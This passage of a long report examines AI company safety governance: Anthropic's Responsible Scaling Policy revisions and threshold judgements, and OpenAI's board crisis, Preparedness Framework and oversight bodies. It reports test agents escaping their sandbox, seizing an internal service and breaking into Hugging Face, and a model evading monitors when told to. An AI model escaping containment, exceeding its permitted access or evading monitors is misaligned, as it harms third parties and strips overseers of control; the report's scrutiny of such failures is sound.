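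The RSP starts from what a model can do, whoever is asking, while Google's and Microsoft's reviews start from a product or a customer's request. The RSP's approach suits a general-purpose model because a chemistry teacher and someone planning a poisoning can both use it through the same chat window.

### The rule of 2023

The first version of the policy worked in this order:

1. Anthropic described a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards that a model with this ability would need.
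2. While it trained more powerful models, it tested them for the ability at fixed intervals.
3. If the tests found the ability, Anthropic had to put the safeguards in place before going further.
4. If the safeguards weren't ready, it had to pause.

The policy had two kinds of safeguards. Security measures protect a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Deployment measures keep users from getting dangerous help through the product.

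Anthropic sorted both models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful potential for catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for the chatbots of 2023, which could give some dangerous information but little that a search engine couldn't. ASL-3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic left the definitions of ASL-4 and above for later.

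The pause was the most demanding part of Anthropic's promise. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, in which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind. "Implicitly" is an odd word for such a large commitment, but the requirement to pause follows from the four steps anyway.

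Anthropic also built a margin for error into its tests. They had to give warning while a model was still well short of the dangerous ability, with a sixfold buffer in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the training methods). Otherwise a model could pass one test and be far beyond the danger threshold by the next.

### From fixed tests to arguments

Anthropic had revised the policy eight times by July 2026, and Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current in December. The changes that altered a promise most, as recorded in the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), were these:

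| Version | Earlier promise | Later promise |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests fixed in advance decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards | Anthropic must make a case that the model is far enough from the threshold |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full testing every three months | Full testing after six months of accumulated improvements, or a fourfold rise in effective compute |
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model that can copy itself and survive on its own gets stronger safeguards | Such a model gets further testing |
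| 2.1, March 2025 | Define the tests for the next level by the time models reach the current one | Reconsider all thresholds whenever the safeguards go up a level |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security excludes only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | It excludes all sophisticated insiders and all who work for a state |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Don't train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Publish plans and risk assessments, and delay only in certain competitive situations |
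| 3.3, May 2026 | The threshold for novel weapons concerns help to expert-backed teams | It concerns replacing a world-leading specialist |
| 3.4, July 2026 | All staff with regular clearance see unredacted risk reports | At least 200 employees see them |

In version 2.0, Anthropic replaced fixed tests with arguments because a test written in advance could miss a new danger or signal one much too early. It had also found that testing every three months left its teams little time to improve the tests. Both reasons are believable. But the change also made an embarrassing result less likely, because a company can keep adjusting an argument until it is satisfied. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* stressed that the core commitment was unchanged, which was true at the time.

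### The first use of ASL-3

In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *System card* (2025), published with the model, covers many biology tests. These included trials of how much the model helps people plan to acquire a biological weapon, hard virology questions, attempts to get past DNA manufacturers' screening, and probing by experts.

These tests did not prove that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but Anthropic could not rule it out. Version 2.0 required the company to show that a model was safely below the threshold, so it released Opus 4 with the ASL-3 measures switched on. These included classifiers (separate programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones), exemptions for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and tighter security for the model's weights.

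The policy worked much as designed. Uncertainty led to more protection, and Anthropic had that protection ready, so it didn't have to choose between keeping its promise and releasing its product. The case is weaker evidence of what would have happened if the classifiers had been six months late.

It also came just after a convenient amendment. On 14 May, Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from the people its ASL-3 security had to withstand, and called the revision minor. It reasoned that the weapons threat comes from large numbers of users reaching an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that gets past the safeguards) than through theft by one of a few employees. The argument is decent, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier, when Anthropic was not about to be held to the standard.

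The next level, ASL-4, was harder. Anthropic was preparing safeguards for it by late 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews each system card at length, noted in *Claude Opus 4.5* that keeping that model at ASL-3 had been a "non-trivial decision". In February 2026, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, he thought Anthropic had reached the right answer again but that its process was "breaking down" and could not be relied on for the next generation. Later that month Anthropic stopped using the levels to define what future models would need. It now considers a fixed list of controls too rigid, and asks instead what kind of argument a developer should be able to make.

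### The end of the promise to pause

As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the whole policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. This commitment did not depend on what competitors did. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February 2026, removed the unconditional commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, called this version the policy's most significant update yet.

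Version 3 lists the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what others do, along with more demanding measures it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For example, it recommends that every developer of a model that could dramatically speed up AI research secure the model's weights against even the best-resourced attackers, roughly at the fourth of five levels defined by the research institute RAND. Anthropic itself promises ambitious research projects on security.

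Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those past its threshold for automated AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

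The obvious gap is that Anthropic has not promised to delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless. One reckless company is enough to lift the obligation in the second case. People were most worried about this kind of race when the first policy came out. Since April 2026 the policy has also said that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but this wording only expresses an attitude and is not binding.

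Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models, so the total risk could go up. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

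The argument is serious, but Anthropic could just as well have made it in 2023. Anthropic also concedes in the new text that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by an Anthropic insider, points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions specifically warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But if the old text already let Anthropic drop the promise in a reckless race, the company could have kept it until that race came, then dropped it publicly and given its reasons. The argument for dropping it early is that a company shouldn't advertise a commitment it expects to break.

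Many people had thought the RSP was more than a plan. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company, often in reply to complaints that Anthropic had broken a vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward. The insider accepts that Anthropic is responsible for this impression. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely concluded that it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything.

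The second conclusion goes too far, since Anthropic did put ASL-3 into effect. But the old promise mattered most when keeping it would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew it before that happened.

### Who approves a decision, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has replaced the fixed rule with a risk report, which it publishes every three to six months. The company must estimate the danger that remains after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. Staff experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead.

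The officer is an employee who runs the policy day to day, proposes amendments, interprets unclear passages, approves decisions about models, and receives reports of violations. Anthropic has added some protection against the conflict of interest this creates. Staff can report anonymously to an executive outside the officer's chain of command, complaints about the officer go to a member of the board of directors, and no contract may stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

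The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, sit above management. Under Anthropic's 2023 design, the trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the directors, and that number was to grow to a majority of the board. Google's council and Axon's ethics board had no comparable power. Trustees who think the company is reckless can influence it without resigning, by choosing different directors.

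The trust's powers under the RSP are narrower. Anthropic must brief it regularly and send it every risk report. Since version 3.2, of April 2026, the trust can also demand an outside review of a report, and Anthropic needs its consent to the choice of reviewers. The trust can veto a report in one case, when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models make the danger unavoidable. Both the board and the trust must then approve the report. A veto makes sense here because a company in a race will find that argument very tempting.

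The trustees learn about ordinary decisions after Amodei and the officer have made them. The board approves changes to the policy "in consultation with" the trust, so the trustees can object to an amendment but not block it. Under the 2023 design, a large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. The trust's power to elect directors is strong, but it works too slowly to be of much use in the week before a launch.

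### The biology judgements of 2026

The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic imagines a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities but, without the model, would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists in the world.

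This wording dates from version 3.3. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* compares it with the old definition, which covered help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic called the change a clarification in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, but wrote in its own changelog that the change "revises" the threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, argues that the new test is strictly harder to meet and so weakens the policy. He writes that a lack of top virologists is only one of several barriers that protect the public, and that a well-funded state might succeed with second-tier virologists. He is right that the new test is harder to meet, so "clarification" was the wrong word, but whether the old wording described the danger better is less clear.

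Claude Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic judged under version 3. *Section 2*, a summary of that part of its system card, describes how the emphasis moved from ruling a capability in or out towards judging the overall level of risk. By June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* described the CB-2 judgement for Mythos 5 as much less clear than before. In early September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 placed that model at CB-1 and below CB-2 "with some uncertainty".

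Anthropic relied on that judgement when it assessed Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2. So Anthropic treated it as CB-1 and released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as its Fable models. Reasoning from the previous model is efficient, and it is sound when the step between models is small. It could go wrong over a series of small steps in which each model is only slightly better than one that had passed.

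For Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, Anthropic had teams work with the model for 16 hours on demanding scientific problems, including one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another on rare-earth elements. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in one exercise and 14 of the 16 in the other thought they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2.

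That is a lot of help, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the best reports came from people who were already phage experts. The model repeatedly cited loosely relevant papers and presented small variations on known work as new ideas. Anthropic concluded that it was very good at searching the literature and at computation, but poor at identifying what matters. The model stayed below CB-2 because that threshold is about replacing an expert's judgement.

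Mowshowitz agrees with the result but criticizes the method, because nobody has said what score would have crossed the threshold. He also doubts that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance. The 2023 rule was supposed to address this by setting the tests beforehand.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, published on the website of a group called MCNAIR, reaches much the same conclusion about the previous model, Mythos 5.1. Its reviewers also accept that the model was probably below CB-2, but they object that the finding may rest on fewer than ten human experts, with just three judging the chemical tests. They estimate that the human participants in an exercise on designing RNA sequences had between two and ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may understate what it can do. They were most worried that Anthropic had let outside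 testers examine the model for other risks but had disclosed no such check for chemical and biological ones.

The CB-2 verdict matters less than all this suggests. If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to extend ASL-3 protections to a wider set of uses and advise policymakers on detecting the threat. The public versions of its recent models already have expanded biological safeguards, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that only vetted organisations can use the same model with looser ones. If Anthropic wrongly decided that a model had not crossed the threshold, users would therefore probably still get much the same product. Anthropic also recommends much stronger protection of model weights at CB-2, but this is advice to the industry, and the company would not be obliged to follow it whatever the verdict.

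### A threshold met by expectation

The day after it released Mythos 5.2, Anthropic disclosed that it had crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Under the RSP, Anthropic crosses this threshold if a model could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also does so if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, with further acceleration likely.

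Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic's example is a normal year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, the gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the disclosure came about. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it warned in a 2 November amendment to its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, placed that model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because one is about a model and the other about the company. Zinner found no announcement in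 Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

Relying on forecasts is defensible here. A benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for proof will act late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, read the unredacted section on this subject in Anthropic's August risk report. The public version gave the acceleration as "less than a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private figures that it was 1.97 and considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations thought it probably had not. METR could not pass on the forecasts because Anthropic had redacted them.

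Mowshowitz had accepted the biology verdict on Mythos 5.2 but rejected this one. He cited a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three times.

Crossing the threshold has consequences, but none of them is an automatic stop. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It must get an outside review of any risk report on such a model if redactions hide something important. The two promises about delay also begin to apply. Under the 2025 policy, the company would have had to stop unless it first showed that its safeguards were adequate.

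### Whether publication restrains the company

Anthropic writes its policy, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and amends the thresholds. It revised the definition for novel weapons in May 2026 and the one for automated research in July. Both times, its models were already close enough to the threshold for the wording to matter. Anthropic may judge its models honestly, but people can't learn much from its assessments when it can also change the thresholds.

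Anthropic's defenders can answer that a published threshold makes any retreat visible, and there is good evidence for this. Critics of the new CB-2 definition could quote both versions. Anthropic keeps the old texts online with the changes marked, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on policy changes since the last report. Google did not mark the change when it removed its exclusions on weapons.

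Not all the revisions look self-serving. It is hard to define a threshold before any model has come near it, and Anthropic admits that the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Four months after revising that threshold, the company declared that it had been met, even though this was awkward to tell prospective shareholders. In its August risk report, it also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

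But making a retreat visible doesn't prevent it. In February 2026 anyone could read that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, and newspapers reported it, but the company did not restore the promise. Publicity works on a company that fears losing staff or customers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that this pressure is strong, because recruits choose Anthropic for its responsible practices and tell its competitors so. If he is right, Anthropic should have lost recruits by breaking a well-known promise, but it is hard to tell from outside whether it did.

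Publication also helps only with what Anthropic publishes. Outside testers can fill part of the gap, on terms that vary. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) worked unpaid, had ten business days of access for its capability tests, and let Anthropic review and edit its summary before signing off on the final text. It was not asked to verify that Anthropic had complied with any threshold. The reviewers of risk reports have more freedom, since Anthropic can restrict them only from revealing confidential information. About once a year another outside firm must check whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, though not whether its conclusions were right. (The company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't settle that either.)

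Public goals have worked best where they are specific. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks of its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined, by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties of the preceding months. Anthropic also graded this result itself, but it had said beforehand what would count as success, which it did not do for CB-2.

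The roadmap of 19 October added a harder goal. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic will propose a policy on how fast AI research should go, not only on which models are safe to release. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier, so it made this pause without one.

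This pause applied to release, whereas the 2023 pause applied to training. Amodei still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and wants to slow it down with speed limits that would keep AI from taking over its own improvement. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse, but it does much less about automated research or a model that sabotages its successors, since both dangers arise among models the company uses internally. Version 3.4 of the policy sets no conditions for ending such a pause, so Anthropic will also decide when to end it.

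## OpenAI: a nonprofit board and a preparedness framework

The directors of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, could dismiss its chief executive without shareholder approval. They did so in November 2023 but had to take him back within five days. They could act faster than Anthropic's trustees, who can change who sits on that company's board, but only slowly.

### A company under a nonprofit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Donations couldn't pay for the computing power this took, so in 2019 it set up a company that could accept investors' money. The nonprofit controlled the company. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that cap would go to the nonprofit.

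The directors owed their duty to the mission, not to investors. Most of them had to be independent, meaning they owned no shares in the company. OpenAI advised investors to think of their investment almost as a donation. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 but had no seat on the board.

Few companies have given so much formal power to people with no financial stake. But the directors met only occasionally and relied on the chief executive for much of what they knew about the business.

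### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman, the chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the outsiders Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, held the other two seats. The board also removed Brockman as its chair, and he resigned from the company. The directors' only public explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft learned of the decision just before the public did.

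Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. The board instead appointed its second interim chief executive in three days. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there and offered jobs to OpenAI employees who wanted to join them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. The signers included Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman.

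Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. D'Angelo stayed on the board and two new directors joined him, while Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left.

A law firm hired by the new board concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not from worries about product safety or finances. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Two months later, Toner said Altman had withheld information and given the board inaccurate accounts of OpenAI's safety procedures. Both explanations could be right, because directors who can't trust what the chief executive tells them can't oversee safety, even if no particular product led them to act.

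### Why legal control was not enough

Nobody seriously disputed the directors' right to dismiss Altman. But they controlled a legal entity whose value lay mostly in employees who were free to leave.

Those employees had money at stake, because OpenAI was preparing to let many of them sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Loyalty to Altman and anger at an unexplained decision also mattered, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

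Microsoft made the OpenAI staff's threat to leave believable. It supplied the data centres where OpenAI trained and ran its models, had a licence to use those models, and could afford to hire everyone, so the staff could have resumed much the same work at Microsoft.

According to the New York Times, Toner argued during the crisis that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. That position is coherent for a nonprofit with a duty to humanity, since having no company may be better than having a reckless one. But the same people would probably have built the same technology at Microsoft, with no nonprofit above them, so even directors who didn't care about investors had a reason to give in.

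The board also made mistakes by giving employees no examples of what Altman had done and having no permanent successor ready. More preparation might have kept some employees on its side, though I doubt many boards could have held out against both the share sale and Microsoft's offer. Employee pressure, which had pushed Google towards restraint in 2018, restored an executive whom OpenAI's board no longer trusted.

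### The promise of 20% of computing power

Sutskever also led OpenAI's "Superalignment" team with the researcher Jan Leike. The company created the team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, spread over four years.

Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests.

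The promise was hard to enforce. A fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 would become a much smaller share of its total as the company bought more chips. OpenAI set no yearly amounts and published no accounts of the computing power it provided, so outsiders learned of the shortfall only from employees.

The same percentage appeared again in August 2026, but it described monitoring rather than a budget for alignment research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that monitoring the company's models added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run them.

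### A safety committee and conditions from two states

Less than two weeks after Leike left, OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model* lists its leaders as three directors and Altman, who had rejoined the board in March. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman would be examining his own decisions as an executive. He left the committee in September 2024. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and the committee gained the power to delay a release.

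In December 2024, OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the company and turning the company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Former employees and others objected. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, oversee charities and could have challenged the plan in court. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control.

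OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. It abolished the caps on investors' returns, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company's shares. The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the deal on several conditions:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
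- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can demand stronger safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings.
- OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance.

OpenAI would have to answer to two public officials if it dropped these conditions, whereas Google could delete its weapons exclusions without anyone's consent. Halting a release is also easier than dismissing a chief executive, because it doesn't threaten employees' shares or give them a reason to leave.

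However, there was little separation between the two boards. At first every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, and the conditions required only that, within a year, two Foundation directors not do so. The company also depended on employees who could leave and on suppliers of computing power.

### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, on 18 December 2023, less than a month after Altman's return. OpenAI (2023) called it "a living document". The first version covered four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models that act autonomously. OpenAI rated each as low, medium, high or critical. It could release a model only if every risk was medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and could continue developing one only if every risk was high or lower.

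OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, concentrates on harms that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has three main categories and two capability thresholds:

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps someone with basic technical training create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produces a biological threat without human help |
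| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of significant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or attacks such targets in new ways when given only a goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research, or makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

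A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. At the Critical level it also needs them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified those safeguards.

Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing models above medium risk and would now consider releasing high-risk ones. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, while "High" now describes what a model can do without them. However, the new test is vaguer, because safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted soon afterwards, praised the clearer structure but objected that the text set no level of assurance and therefore "isn't much of a commitment".

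OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the framework, saying that it didn't fit the new definition of severe harm and needed society-wide solutions. It would address political manipulation through its usage rules instead. OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), a companion document explaining how its practices fit Californian and European law. The document includes a section on harmful manipulation, one of the risks that developers are expected to assess under the EU's code of practice.

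The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, reviews the test results and planned safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides. That person also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and can act without the group, which in OpenAI's words can't "filibuster". The Safety and Security Committee can ask for reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Changes to the framework go through the same process, so management can rewrite the policy unless the board steps in.

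### If a rival releases a dangerous model

The second version also allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must also judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

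There is some logic to this, because strict refusals at OpenAI protect the public less if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model. But each company can reason that its own release adds little risk, and many small additions can produce a large one. The last condition is also weak when the rival has hardly any safeguards, since it is easy to be more careful than that rival.

Anthropic's trust can veto a risk report that relies mainly on a similar argument, whereas OpenAI requires only an announcement, not an outsider's consent. Other companies' models can also affect OpenAI's decisions without an announcement, because its advisory group considers the risk from those models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient.

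### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off to reveal their full ability. The models got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

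People at OpenAI had several chances to prevent this:

- Months earlier, two employees emailed top executives to say that nobody was monitoring the newest models properly during testing.
- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.
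- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They repaired it, and testing resumed on 7 July.

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own models until 20 July. It announced the connection on 21 July, and Hugging Face's chief executive praised its cooperation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

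OpenAI conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". It said that the leaders responsible for the July response had not known about the message board or understood its significance. Yet OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that responders had found the board eight days earlier. Sabin concluded in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) that the company had both missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

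How OpenAI classified the problem may have contributed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first saw the breach mainly as a security issue, and only later as a case of models choosing methods nobody wanted. A security team can reasonably consider its job done once it has repaired a compromised server, but someone responsible for the models' behaviour would also have asked whether the models would try again.

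The New York Times reported the two employees' emails on 29 September, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). Executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said OpenAI added no security measures. OpenAI's own account is that the information didn't travel far enough up the company, but in the newspaper's account a warning reached the top and the release schedule took priority.

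OpenAI's new procedures deal mainly with the first problem. They set out when employees must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, by contrast, staff had looked for a reason to stop the test. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. But the June alert came two weeks before the breach, so better detection would not have been enough without someone willing to stop the test.

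The Preparedness Framework was not much help either. It deals mostly with releases, and it calls for testing dangerous abilities on a version of the model that rarely refuses. For models rated High for cybersecurity, it required protection against misaligned behaviour before "large-scale internal deployment", which arguably did not include a research model that only a few employees used. On-call staff and incident responders made the decisions in June and July, while the Safety Advisory Group appears in OpenAI's account as a reviewer of the repairs.

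### The first model rated Critical

While OpenAI was still investigating, another model tested the framework's strictest rule. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra, its next major model. It paused only the work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new security requirements.

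This may have complied with the framework, since OpenAI had not yet rated Astra Critical and was specifying the safeguards as it went. But the 2025 text gave detailed examples of safeguards only for High models, and OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework.

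OpenAI did accept some delay. After the Hugging Face breach, it paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on models it planned to release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later. OpenAI had taken less than four weeks to decide what a Critical model needed and to conclude that Astra met those requirements.

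The evidence for the safeguards was mixed. In a test of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, the older model, without its usual safeguards, targeted forbidden systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning and sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when told to. The monitors are an important part of the alert system that OpenAI had just strengthened.

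By November OpenAI was focusing more on the period before release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research as a separate stage, with its own measures for containing models.

### Dismissals and outside assessors

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed members of its safety staff who had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that three of them published a letter answering allegations about their dismissal, and that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. The framework relies on employees to report violations, and those who might do so will have noticed the dismissals, even if OpenAI had good grounds for them.

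METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, had investigated the models' behaviour in the incident, while OpenAI reviewed its own handling of the warnings. Seven weeks after signing the September White House accord, OpenAI began a broader arrangement. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They will work on site under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The rules also provide for discussions with employees, who could describe things that test results don't show, such as an executive's reply that a release has to stay on schedule.

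## The 2023 White House commitments and what the signatories did

Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote their own frontier safety framework and could change it without anyone else's agreement. Both also joined other companies in making promises to governments, at the White House in July 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A careful company loses less to its competitors if they have all agreed to the same precautions. Joint promises also let outsiders compare companies on the same terms, and several groups of researchers have done so.

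### Eight promises and three rounds of signatures

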